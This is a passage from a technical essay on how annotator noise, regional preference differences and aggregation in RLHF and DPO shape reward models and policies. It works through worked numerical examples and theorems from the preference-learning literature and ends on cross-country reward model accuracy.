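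A deeper problem is that the ratio never compares two answers to the same question. An annotator who rates every privacy request at 90, however mild, gets a lower ratio than one who rates the mild requests at 20 and the serious ones at 90, though the second may be the more careful judge. This could partly explain why annotators with low ratios gave higher harm ratings (correlation −0.65). The analysis shows that the choice of annotators can change the combined labels, but not that the filtered labels are more valid. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

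### Inconsistency as ambivalence

Inconsistent answers can also come from people who have a real but weak preference. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, lists uncertainty, ambiguous material and genuine disagreement among the reasons why careful annotators give different labels. If someone picks the first answer with probability $p$ each time, independently, they repeat their choice with probability

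$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For $p = 0.8$ this is 68%, the same as the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. One would therefore expect this rate from people who lean 80/20 towards one answer, and the Bradley-Terry model can learn that leaning from enough labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on weak preferences can be reasonable, but they object that inconsistent labels could also come from people with no preference, or from effects of wording and order that a model should not learn.

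Random answers tend to shrink regional differences rather than create them. If 70% of annotators in one country and 40% in another preferred the direct answer, but 30% in each country answered at random, the labels would favour the direct answer 64% and 43% of the time, and the gap would shrink from 30 points to 21. Random choice pulls each figure towards 50%, so it cannot by itself produce opposite majorities.

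However, filtering out inconsistent annotators could change the mix of regions. Suppose two countries supply equal numbers of annotators and a filter removes 20% of them in the first country and 50% in the second. The first country's share rises from 50% to 62%, and support for the direct answer rises from 55% to 58%, although nobody's preferences have changed. The filter could remove more annotators in one country if they work in a second language, or if they use more of the rating scale, which makes a 15-point difference more likely. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, ethnicity, education and other characteristics barely predicted inconsistency in PluriHarms, but its annotators all came from one country.

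### Different readings of the same question

Annotators can interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating the question would not reveal this, because each annotator could still answer consistently.

In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their labels. They often disagreed because they had judged the truth of different things. In about 13% of the dataset, annotators chose the same label but understood the text differently.

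Survey researchers study this problem as measurement invariance. A question is invariant if people with the same underlying attitude answer it in the same way whichever country they live in. In a standard model, person $i$ in country $c$ gives question $j$ the rating

$$x_{ij} = \tau_{jc} + \lambda_{jc}\,\theta_i + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the person's attitude, $\lambda_{jc}$ is how strongly the question reflects that attitude in their country, $\tau_{jc}$ is the expected rating from someone whose attitude is zero, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Configural invariance means that the same questions measure the same attitudes in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal values of $\lambda$, and scalar invariance requires equal values of $\tau$ as well. Researchers usually want scalar invariance before they treat a difference between national averages as a difference in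 attitudes.

Well-known surveys often fail these tests. According to Wightman and colleagues, Alemán and Woods concluded in 2016 that value measures from the World Values Survey lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a similar finding by Sokolov about Welzel's index of "emancipative values". Welzel rejects strict invariance as a requirement for comparing countries, while Meuleman and colleagues argue that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. The large national gaps in opinion surveys may therefore partly reflect differences in how people understood the questions.

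Differences in how people interpret the question are harder to separate from differences in preferences when developers only ask which answer is better. If people in one country take "better" to mean more considerate, that may show what they want from a chatbot. When the instructions name a specific criterion, such as factual accuracy, reading them differently is more clearly an error.

### Rating scales and translation

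People also differ in how they use a scale. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), three groups of listeners rated music from 1 to 5 on twelve descriptors. The Japanese group gave higher ratings on both positive and negative descriptors. Each group's pattern of high and low ratings remained after the researchers standardised the scores.

Asking annotators to choose between two answers removes this kind of offset, because adding half a point to both scores doesn't change which is higher. Differences in how people use a scale are therefore a bigger problem for datasets of ratings, such as PRISM, than for simple comparisons. The problem returns when developers use the strength of a preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, tested models only on pairs where annotators had called one answer much better. In a project covering several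 countries, this rule would discard more labels from countries where people avoid the ends of a scale.

Comparisons offer less protection against bad translation. A translator may make a casual answer sound rude while leaving a formal one unchanged, which would shift choices towards the formal answer. Even rewording within English can change ratings. In PluriHarms, two equivalent versions of the reactor request had average harm ratings of 80 and 65, though the averages for the other two equivalent pairs differed by about a point or less.

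### Tired or distressed annotators

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained stress come to favour answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from stressed annotators, and stress raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$, the overall probability becomes

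$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without stress. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, the shift is 3 percentage points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove it, because the errors all go in the same direction. A change from 50% to 53% widens the best-fitting reward gap by 0.12. If $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's odds of giving the comforting answer over the other then rise by a factor of about 3.3.

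Stress could look like a regional difference in preferences if working conditions vary between countries. If stressed annotators produced half the labels in one country and none in the other, the same $\delta$ would create a gap of 7.5 points between two groups with identical preferences.

Shared conditions can also make a regional difference in labels look more certain than it is. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same group, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

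All these values are illustrative, and the five predictions and audit protocol from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are proposals. Their evidence comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where reports describe repeated exposure to violent material, heavy workloads and little psychological support. They offer no direct evidence that the same strain occurs in preference ranking or changes which answers people choose.

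They also plan a pilot study comparing three versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, on 200 prompts. It would test whether their measures of comforting language work, but not whether stressed annotators caused that language. Their most direct prediction is that annotators increasingly prefer validating answers as they see more distressing content. Testing this prediction requires records of individual annotators' work, which companies do not publish.

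### Real disagreement

Despite these problems, much disagreement between annotators appears to be genuine. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people compared the same answers, mostly to requests from real users. Annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting slight preferences.

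The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each disagreement. The most common cause was the length and detail of the answers, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% respectively, and ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which some annotators might miss or consider less serious, contributed to 14% and 24%.

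Most of these causes are matters of taste, but the researchers inferred them from the answers rather than asking the annotators. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* found that annotators' own reasons for their labels differed noticeably from those linguists had proposed. *Diverging Preferences* also doesn't compare countries, so it can't show whether regional gaps have the same causes.

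A reward model could represent an even split among annotators by giving both answers nearly equal scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether small score gaps identified the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair without such disagreement. Guessing gives 0.5, and the standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label rather than the majority's.

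A model that also predicted how much opinions of each answer would vary did better, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. So developers can't rely on ordinary reward scores to find the answers that divide regions, and need to compare the labels directly.

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) gives evidence that labels differ by country even within one language. Annotators from several English-speaking countries judged whether English posts were hateful. On average, labels from two countries matched 79% of the time, 2.62 standard deviations below the average for random groups of annotators. Translation and ordinary disagreement between individuals are unlikely to explain this, but people in different countries may have understood "hate speech" differently.

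### How to check a regional gap

Developers can test the rival explanations by adding four checks to their data collection.

Researchers can check how consistently annotators label by showing them some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator and estimate that a 5% rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats each, the standard error is about 10 percentage points for one annotator but about 1 point for a regional average of 100 annotators. Repeating items early and late in a shift also helps detect fatigue.

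Annotation tasks in each region can include the same anchor items, on which attentive people everywhere should agree. One example is a pair of responses in which one is correct and the other only repeats the prompt.

Researchers can use the same prompts and answers in every region. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this in their five-country survey, and professional translators prepared the texts.

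Finally, they can separate the effects of language and country. They can compare people who share a language but live in different countries, such as Spanish speakers in Mexico and Spain, and they can assign bilingual annotators within a country to one of their languages. The assignment should be random because Indians who choose English may differ in education or income from those who choose Hindi.

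| Check | Result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Annotators in one region repeat their choices less often | More random answers or weaker preferences in that region |
| Repeated items | Choices move in one direction during a shift | An effect of fatigue or strain |
| Shared anchor items | One region often misses the clear best answer | Unclear instructions, poor translation or lack of care |
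| Shared anchor items | One region rates every anchor higher | Different use of the scale |
| Same prompts and answers | The gap disappears | The regions had been judging different material |
| Language varied separately | Randomly assigned languages produce a gap within one country | An effect of translation or of the language itself |
| Language varied separately | A gap remains between countries that share a language | Translation is not the only cause |

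If a gap remains after all these checks, working conditions or different readings may still explain it. Hiring through at least two vendors in each country would help separate the vendor's effect from the country's. To check for different readings, developers could interview annotators or ask them separately which answer is more informative and which is more considerate. If people in both countries agree on these points but still choose different answers, the most likely explanation is that they weigh information and consideration differently, which is a real difference in preferences.

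## What does one model learn from regions that disagree?

Suppose a developer has run these checks and a difference in preferences remains. For one prompt, people in region A prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 0.9, and people in region B with probability 0.2. The developer trains a single model on labels from both regions and keeps no record of where each annotator lives. The model can learn only the pooled preference from these labels, the average of the regions' preference probabilities weighted by their shares of the data.

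### Two regions and two answers

If region A's annotators prefer answer 1 90% of the time, region B's prefer it 20% of the time, and region A supplies 70% of the labels, the pooled preference for answer 1 is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. The best-fitting reward gap is log(0.69/0.31), or 0.80, so answer 1 gets the higher score. For the next round, the developer hires more people in region B, and region A's share falls to 40%. The pooled preference drops to 0.48 and the reward gap to −0.08, so answer 2 now gets the higher score, even though preferences within each region are unchanged. The order reverses once region A's share drops below about 43%.

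The effect on the policy is much larger. Suppose the reference policy is indifferent, meaning that it gives both answers the same probability. With $\bar p$ for the pooled preference, the formula for the best policy becomes

$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} = \left(\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 1$, the policy would give answer 1 as often as the annotators chose it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy's odds of giving answer 1 are the annotators' odds raised to the tenth power. A DPO policy trained to minimum loss on the first round's labels then gives answer 1 with odds of about 3,000 to 1. If it is trained on the second round's labels instead, the probability is about 31%.

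| | Region A supplies 70% of labels | Region A supplies 40% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled preference for answer 1 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Fitted reward gap | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Probability that the policy gives answer 1 | 99.97% | 31% |
| Chance that a user in region A gets the answer they prefer | 90% | 35% |
| Chance that a user in region B gets the answer they prefer | 20% | 61% |

### Why more labels do not help

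For a single pair of answers, the expected loss at a reward gap of $\Delta$ is

$$L(\Delta) = -\bar p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-\bar p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - \bar p$, which is zero only where the predicted probability equals the pooled preference, regardless of the number of labels. At the first mix, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 labels and about 0.15 points with 100,000. The larger dataset estimates the pooled preference of 0.69 more precisely, but 0.69 is not the preference in either region.

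Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive the same result for any number of groups.

Adding labels from a second round does not correct the first round either. If the developer combines equal numbers of labels from both rounds, the pooled preference for answer 1 is 0.585, and the fully fitted policy gives that answer about 97% of the time. With labels from only the second round, it would give that answer 31% of the time.

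If the developer records each annotator's region, the same labels yield a separate estimate for each region, 0.9 and 0.2. The developer can then decide what to do about the difference.

### Why early stopping softens the result

In practice, developers usually make only a few passes through the data and stop before the policy is fully fitted. DPO training starts at the reference policy, where the odds in the example are even. Let $h$ be the logarithm of the odds of answer 1. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to $h$ is

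$$\beta\,\big(\sigma(\beta h) - \bar p\big)$$

This is −0.019 at the start of training on the first mix and shrinks towards zero as $h$ approaches its final value of 8, so $h$ changes more slowly as it nears 8. If training stops when $h$ is 4, the odds are about 55 to 1 instead of 3,000 to 1. If it stops when $h$ is 2, they are about 7 to 1, and the policy still gives answer 2 about 12% of the time. Developers using RLHF can get a similar effect by ending reinforcement learning early.

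Stopping early also limits memorisation. Most preference datasets have one label per comparison, and for a single label the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ keeps falling as the gap grows. A large model that fitted every example perfectly would keep widening each gap in favour of the response its one annotator chose. The figure of 0.80 therefore depends on the model learning a general pattern from many similar comparisons.

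But early stopping changes only how strongly the policy favours an answer. The labels still favour the same answer, and the policy stays closer to the reference policy, which may suit one region better than the other.

### Hidden context and Borda count

With only two answers, the reward model gives the higher score to the one that most of the pooled annotators prefer. With three or more, the result also depends on how each answer fares against all the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model learns in this case in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. In most preference datasets, this includes the annotator's region.

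Their main theorem concerns the Borda count, named after a voting rule. The Borda count of an answer $a$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ is its average chance of winning a comparison:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a \succ b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward model ranks answers in the order of their Borda counts. They assume a finite set of answers, pairs that the developer picks uniformly at random, and unlimited labels. They assume the reward model can assign any scores, subject to a small penalty on large ones.

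Without that penalty, minimising the loss makes each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equal to its average win rate in the labels. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by average win rate.

To see the effect in the two-region example, take the second mix, in which region A supplies 40% of the labels, and add an answer 3. People in region A like it exactly as much as answer 2. People in region B dislike it and choose answer 1 over it 90% of the time. If everyone within a region follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same rewards, the pooled preferences are:

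- 48% for answer 1 over answer 2
- 78% for answer 2 over answer 3
- 90% for answer 1 over answer 3

No single set of scores can produce these three figures, because under the Bradley-Terry model the first two would imply 77% for the third. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove more generally that one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of several. The reward model can therefore only approximate the three figures. If all three pairs are equally common, it predicts 53%, 83% and 85%.

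Answer 1 now scores 0.12 higher than answer 2, whereas before it scored 0.08 lower. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy favours answer 1 over answer 2 by about 3.3 to 1, even though 52% of annotators still choose answer 2 when they see the two side by side. Answer 1 has moved ahead because it beats answer 3 more often than answer 2 does.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who understand this have an incentive to misreport their preferences. People in region A could give answer 1 a further advantage by claiming to prefer answer 3 to answer 2.

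### Strong and weak preferences

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training on their choices would make the chatbot mention the grants less often, which is a slight convenience for the majority but a serious loss for the students who need them.

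Suppose 80% of the users have high incomes. If the information lowers each of their utilities by 1 unit and raises each low-income student's by 10, providing it raises average utility by 1.2. If it raises each low-income student's utility by only 2, providing it lowers average utility by 0.4. When everyone chooses the answer they prefer, the labels split 80% to 20% against providing the information in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank answers by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

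They also tested hidden context on human labels, using a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators picked the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The two criteria stand in for two regions. The researchers then had their reward models score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The combined model judged helpfulness almost as well as the helpfulness-only model, at 68.2% against 72.6%, but it favoured harmful answers much more often than the harmlessness-only model.

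Siththaranjan and colleagues detected the conflict without knowing which instruction each annotator had followed. They trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, then measured how much of the variation in scores the answer itself explained. With one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A developer could treat a drop like this as a warning that a new group of annotators is judging by different standards, but couldn't tell from it whether their region was the reason.

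### What DPO optimises

Shirali and colleagues asked what a developer should want from DPO when users differ. They divide people into types $u$, each with its own reward function, and take the average reward across types as the goal. Regions can serve as types if the people in each have similar preferences. DPO would reach this goal if the following approximation were exact, where $\Delta r_u$ is the difference between two answers' rewards for type $u$:

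$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta r_u)\big] \approx \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta r_u]\big)$$

The left-hand side is the pooled preference, which determines the labels. The right-hand side is the preference of an imaginary person whose rewards are the average of everyone's.

The average reward gap and the gap that DPO learns can favour opposite answers. If everyone within each region has the same rewards, region A's 90% preference for answer 1 corresponds to a reward gap of 2.20, and region B's 20% corresponds to a gap of −1.39. When region A makes up 40% of the population, the average gap is 0.05 in favour of answer 1, but DPO learns a gap of −0.08. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that maximises average reward (minus the penalty) gives answer 1 about 62% of the time, twice as often as the DPO policy. The gaps differ because the logistic function flattens out. Region A's preference is 1.6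 times as strong as region B's in terms of reward, but it moves the choice probability only 1.3 times as far from 50%.

If region A's 90% instead reflected a split between people with fixed, opposite preferences, the labels would look the same but the rewards would be very different. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the ranking of answers by average reward from anonymous comparisons. The proof covers any case with at least two answers, at least two types of annotator and choice probabilities that vary smoothly with reward. An approximate correction is possible if we know which labels came from the same person, because pairs of labels from one person show how much rewards vary between people.

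DPO also maximises a Borda count. Shirali and colleagues adapt the theorem from Siththaranjan and colleagues to datasets where some answers appear more often than others, as long as the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of answers in the dataset, DPO ranks an answer by how often it would beat one drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. The ranking therefore depends on which answers the developer chose to compare, even with unlimited data.

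In the two-region example, if answers 1 and 2 are equally common, answer 3 reverses their order only when it makes up more than about 15% of the answers annotators see. Below that share, answer 2 ranks first. A developer could cross this threshold just by sampling answers from a newer model, and might then mistake the new ranking for a change in what annotators want.

Shirali and colleagues show the same effect with survey data. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 people in the United States how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers split the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who named neither party (7%). They used each group's answers to estimate its reward for each option, then calculated how DPO would rank the options.

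When all four options appeared equally often in the comparisons, the third option ranked first, although each group ranked it second or third. Ranking by average reward put the fourth option first. The researchers then changed how often each option appeared, moving 20% of the total probability from some options to others. This changed the top choice, although the three groups' estimated preferences stayed the same.

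The researchers chose this question to illustrate the problem, but they also checked 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. Changing how often the options appeared could alter the ranking for 306 of them, or 20%, and the top choice for 136. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the probability between options was enough to alter the ranking. For the other 80% of questions, the ranking was the same however often each option appeared. The data cover survey options and groups within one country, so the percentages may be quite different for chatbot answers and regions.

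### The single-reward impossibility result

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how badly a single reward model fits each group. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters of the reward model for the whole population and $\phi_u^*$ those for group $u$ alone. Then

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)}{4D}$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is group $u$'s share of the labels, and $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the numerical features that describe an answer. The term $\epsilon$ is how much further group $u$'s preferences are from those of a chosen comparison group than any third group's are. The guaranteed mismatch is therefore largest for a small group with unusual preferences.

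For a single pair of answers, the distance between a region's preference and the pooled preference is the gap between the two regions multiplied by the other region's share. In the first mix, region A's share is 70%, region B's is 30%, and the gap is 70 points. The pooled preference is therefore 21 points from region A's (0.3 × 70) and 49 points from region B's (0.7 × 70).

Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result from the reward model to the policy. They compare the policy that RLHF produces with the best policy for group $u$, scoring both by the group's own reward minus the usual penalty. The lower bound on the shortfall grows with $\epsilon$ and with $1-\eta(u)$, and it shrinks as $\beta$ rises, because a strong penalty keeps all policies close to the reference.

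The theorem assumes that labels are unlimited, each group follows the Bradley-Terry model, the reward is a linear function of bounded features, and one group is uniquely the furthest from the rest. The proof also assumes that the fitted model matches the pooled preference exactly. This is possible for one pair of answers but generally not for three or more answers, as the example with answer 3 shows.

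The impossibility theorem compares a single policy with the policy each group would get if developers trained a model for that group alone. When groups want different things, no single policy can match this benchmark for all of them, however developers train it. The theorem is therefore as much about serving everyone with one policy as about fitting one reward model. Developers cannot use it to predict the size of the shortfall, because the bound includes constants that nobody has measured for a real language model.

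The experiments in the same paper give a better idea of the size. GPT-4 played the part of annotators from two groups with different preferences, and the researchers trained one reward model on the combined labels:

| Majority to minority | Reward accuracy for the majority | Reward accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

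When the majority outnumbered the minority 2:1, the model already did slightly worse than guessing for the minority, and making the minority rarer made little further difference. We would expect this when groups hold opposite views on many pairs and the model follows the larger group. But the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated groups differ, so real regions with milder differences should produce a smaller drop.

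### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines whether RLHF at least produces high average utility when some groups do badly. The paper defines a training method's distortion as the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. The best possible distortion is 1. At a distortion of 2, users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

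They consider one prompt with a finite set of answers and unlimited labels. Each person gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and follows their own Bradley-Terry model, choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa\,(u(y_1)-u(y_2))\big)$. The constant $\kappa$, which Gölz and colleagues write as $\beta$, measures how reliably choices follow utilities and has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient. When each person supplies only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

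$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

If someone would choose the worst possible answer over the best in 1% of comparisons, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and this limit is about 2.34.

Their proof uses a population whose choices split evenly between any two answers. Suppose a region with 19% of the users gives one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. Everyone else gives the special answer 0 and the others 0.1. With $\kappa = 4.6$, the special answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because the 19% choose it nearly every time and everyone else is close to indifferent. Its average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others. But the other answers also split 50/50 against each other, so the labels don't show which answer is special.

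RLHF and DPO have higher distortion than this limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the distortion of both methods is at most the square of the limit, or about 5.5 when $\kappa$ is 4.6. When the policy must stay close to the reference, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $\kappa$. If the developer also chooses the two answers in each pair in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper bound.

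The exponential result comes from an extreme case in which a population chooses among three answers. One of them appears in nearly all the comparisons, although the reference policy hardly ever gives it. The reward model fits that answer well at the expense of the other two, so the policy's choice between those two depends on poor scores. Developers commonly ask annotators to compare the current model's own answers, which reduces the mismatch between the answers compared and the answers the model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high the distortion can be when the compared answers come from the reference policy.

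Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative method, reaches the theoretical limit. It uses no reward scores and looks for a policy whose answers no other permitted policy would beat more than half the time. This protects average utility but not individual regions. If the method had only answers 1 and 2 to choose from and no penalty, it would always give answer 1 at the first mix and always give answer 2 at the second, making it even more sensitive to hiring than DPO is.

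*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group in a list, but only if the model has access to each user's group memberships and can vary its answers by group. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with the paper's method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

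### Where RLHF and DPO differ

In theory, RLHF and DPO both rank answers by Borda count, and they have the same distortion in the model that Gölz and colleagues use.

In practice, RLHF and DPO can perform differently. Shirali and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on chatbot answers relabelled for three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model ranked pairs of answers in the order of the average reward 89.6% of the time, while a DPO policy's implied scores did so 67.4% of the time. Both figures rose by about 4 points when the researchers used labels on which all three types agreed, so the choice of method mattered more in this experiment than the treatment of disagreement. However, length is an easy feature for a reward model to learn, and the researchers did not train an RLHF policy, which could have lost some of the reward model's advantage.

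The methods also differ in how well they can use extra information. If one person from each region labels every pair in the two-region example, both choose answer 1 in 18% of cases and both choose answer 2 in 8%. The natural logarithm of the ratio of 18 to 8 is 0.81, which equals the sum of the two regions' reward gaps. Half of that is the average gap. Shirali and colleagues use this relationship to build a version of DPO that reaches the policy with the best average reward.

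But it discards the other 74% of cases, in which the two people disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, every DPO-style loss that reliably finds this policy must discard all disagreements. A developer who instead fits rewards for each type and averages them can use every label.

### When averaging is defensible

If everyone has to get the same answer and the stakes are equal, following the pooled majority satisfies as many people as possible. At the first mix, answer 1 suits 69% of people. This holds only if the regions' shares of the labels match their shares of the users. If the labels came from the first mix but region A has only 40% of the users, answer 1 suits 48% of users and answer 2 suits 52%. The loss is only 4 points, so a general satisfaction survey might not reveal it, even though 80% of users in region B get the answer they like less.

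Averaging is also safe when people differ in unsystematic ways. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by average utility if each person's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. The proof also requires that small differences in these departures be possible, which rules out only unusual cases. Individual quirks might roughly meet these conditions, but regional differences probably would not, because someone who likes one blunt answer more than average will tend to like other blunt answers more.

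There is a more general argument for averaging rewards rather than, say, maximising the reward of the worst-off group. Adding 5 to all of region B's rewards would leave every choice in the data unchanged, but it could change which region appears worst off. A weighted average avoids this problem because it rises by the same amount for every answer, so the order of the answers stays the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, weighted averages are the only rules with this property. They regard the weights as a social and political choice, and note that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

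The case is strongest for everyday requests, where Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that people in five countries had similar preferences. It is weakest for questions like the one about Pell Grants, where a minority has much more at stake than the majority.

People may disagree about what a good compromise is. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO favours medium summaries. The researchers criticise this as promoting mediocrity, because long and short summaries both have a higher average reward. But only a medium summary gives every group more than its minimum reward, so a developer who can offer only one length might reasonably choose it.

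## How well do reward models work in countries and languages they were not trained on?

Many people use chatbots whose reward models were trained without preference labels from anyone in their country. Such a reward model may handle their language badly and miss mistakes or rude phrases that any native speaker would notice, or it may handle the language well but rank answers as people elsewhere would. More training text in the language should help with the first problem, but the second requires labels from people who live in the users' country. Most tests change the country and the language together, which makes the two problems hard to tell apart.

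### Seven countries, one language

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, came closest to changing only the country. They turned the scores in PRISM, which is entirely in English, into pairs of better and worse answers. They mainly wanted to fine-tune reward models for individual countries, but they also tested two reward models without fine-tuning them: one from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and one from Tülu 3, a more recent family of open models.

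| Country | Test pairs | Reward accuracy, OpenAssistant | Reward accuracy, Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 122 | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Chile | 462 | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| New Zealand | 359 | 56.6% | 61.6% |
| Australia | 411 | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Canada | 346 | 60.4% | 68.8% |
| Israel | 284 | 63.0% | 62.7% |
| South Africa | 281 | 64.1% | 63.4% |
| Average of the seven | | 58.6% | 62.6% |

(The numbers of pairs are the ones that reproduce the published percentages.)

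In Mexico, the OpenAssistant and Tülu 3 reward models both did little better than chance. Tülu 3 was 9 points more accurate than OpenAssistant in Chile and 8 points in Canada, but no better in Israel or South Africa. OpenAssistant's low score in Chile is therefore probably due to a weak reward model rather than unusual preferences among Chileans. Accuracy also doesn't seem to fall with cultural distance from the United States, since OpenAssistant did worse in New Zealand and Australia than in Israel and South Africa.

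The test sets are small. Mexico's has 122 pairs, which gives a standard error of 4.5 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 61%. Even this range is too narrow because it treats the pairs as independent, but four answers to one prompt yield six pairs from the same person. Oh and colleagues accepted any country with more than 20 participants and put 15% of each country's participants in the test set, so a country near the minimum would have only three or four people in its test set.

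These figures also don't show how much accuracy the models lose abroad, because the researchers left out the United States and the United Kingdom, which they treated as representing majority opinion. PRISM has large samples from both countries, so the comparison would be easy to run. The InstructGPT reward model reached about 70% accuracy on new annotators from its own hiring pool, but that is not a comparable baseline because it was a different model tested on different data.

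Another unknown is how well a perfect reward model could do. One of the Chilean pairs consists of two answers about cheating in exams that the participant scored 94 and 93. A one-point gap is close to noise, since PRISM participants' scores for identical answers varied by more than that. Suppose a participant picks the answer that most people in their country prefer with probability $q$, and the reward model picks that answer in a share $a$ of pairs. The expected reward accuracy is

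$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

OpenAssistant's 64.1% in South Africa means that it agrees with the majority on 85% of pairs if $q$ is 0.7, but on only 68% if $q$ is 0.9. For Mexico, the figures are 54% and 52%. Noisy labels could therefore explain much of the shortfall in South Africa, but they would not explain the result in Mexico if a larger sample confirmed it.

PRISM participants chose their own topics, so each country's test set contains different questions, and some countries may have harder pairs. Oh and colleagues also used the untuned OpenAssistant model to score the answer options in GlobalOpinionQA, where people in every country face a shared pool of survey questions. On a scale where 100% means identical distributions, the match between the model's scores and public opinion was 84% for Mexico, 83% for Canada and Chile, and 82% for Australia. Mexico had the worst result on PRISM but the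 best one here, which is a reason not to read its 51.6% on PRISM as a general clash between Mexican values and the reward model.

### One set of preferences, 23 languages

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) changed the language while keeping the preferences fixed. They took nearly 2,900 items from RewardBench, an English benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and translated them into 23 languages with Google Translate. The answer that is better in English counts as better in every language.

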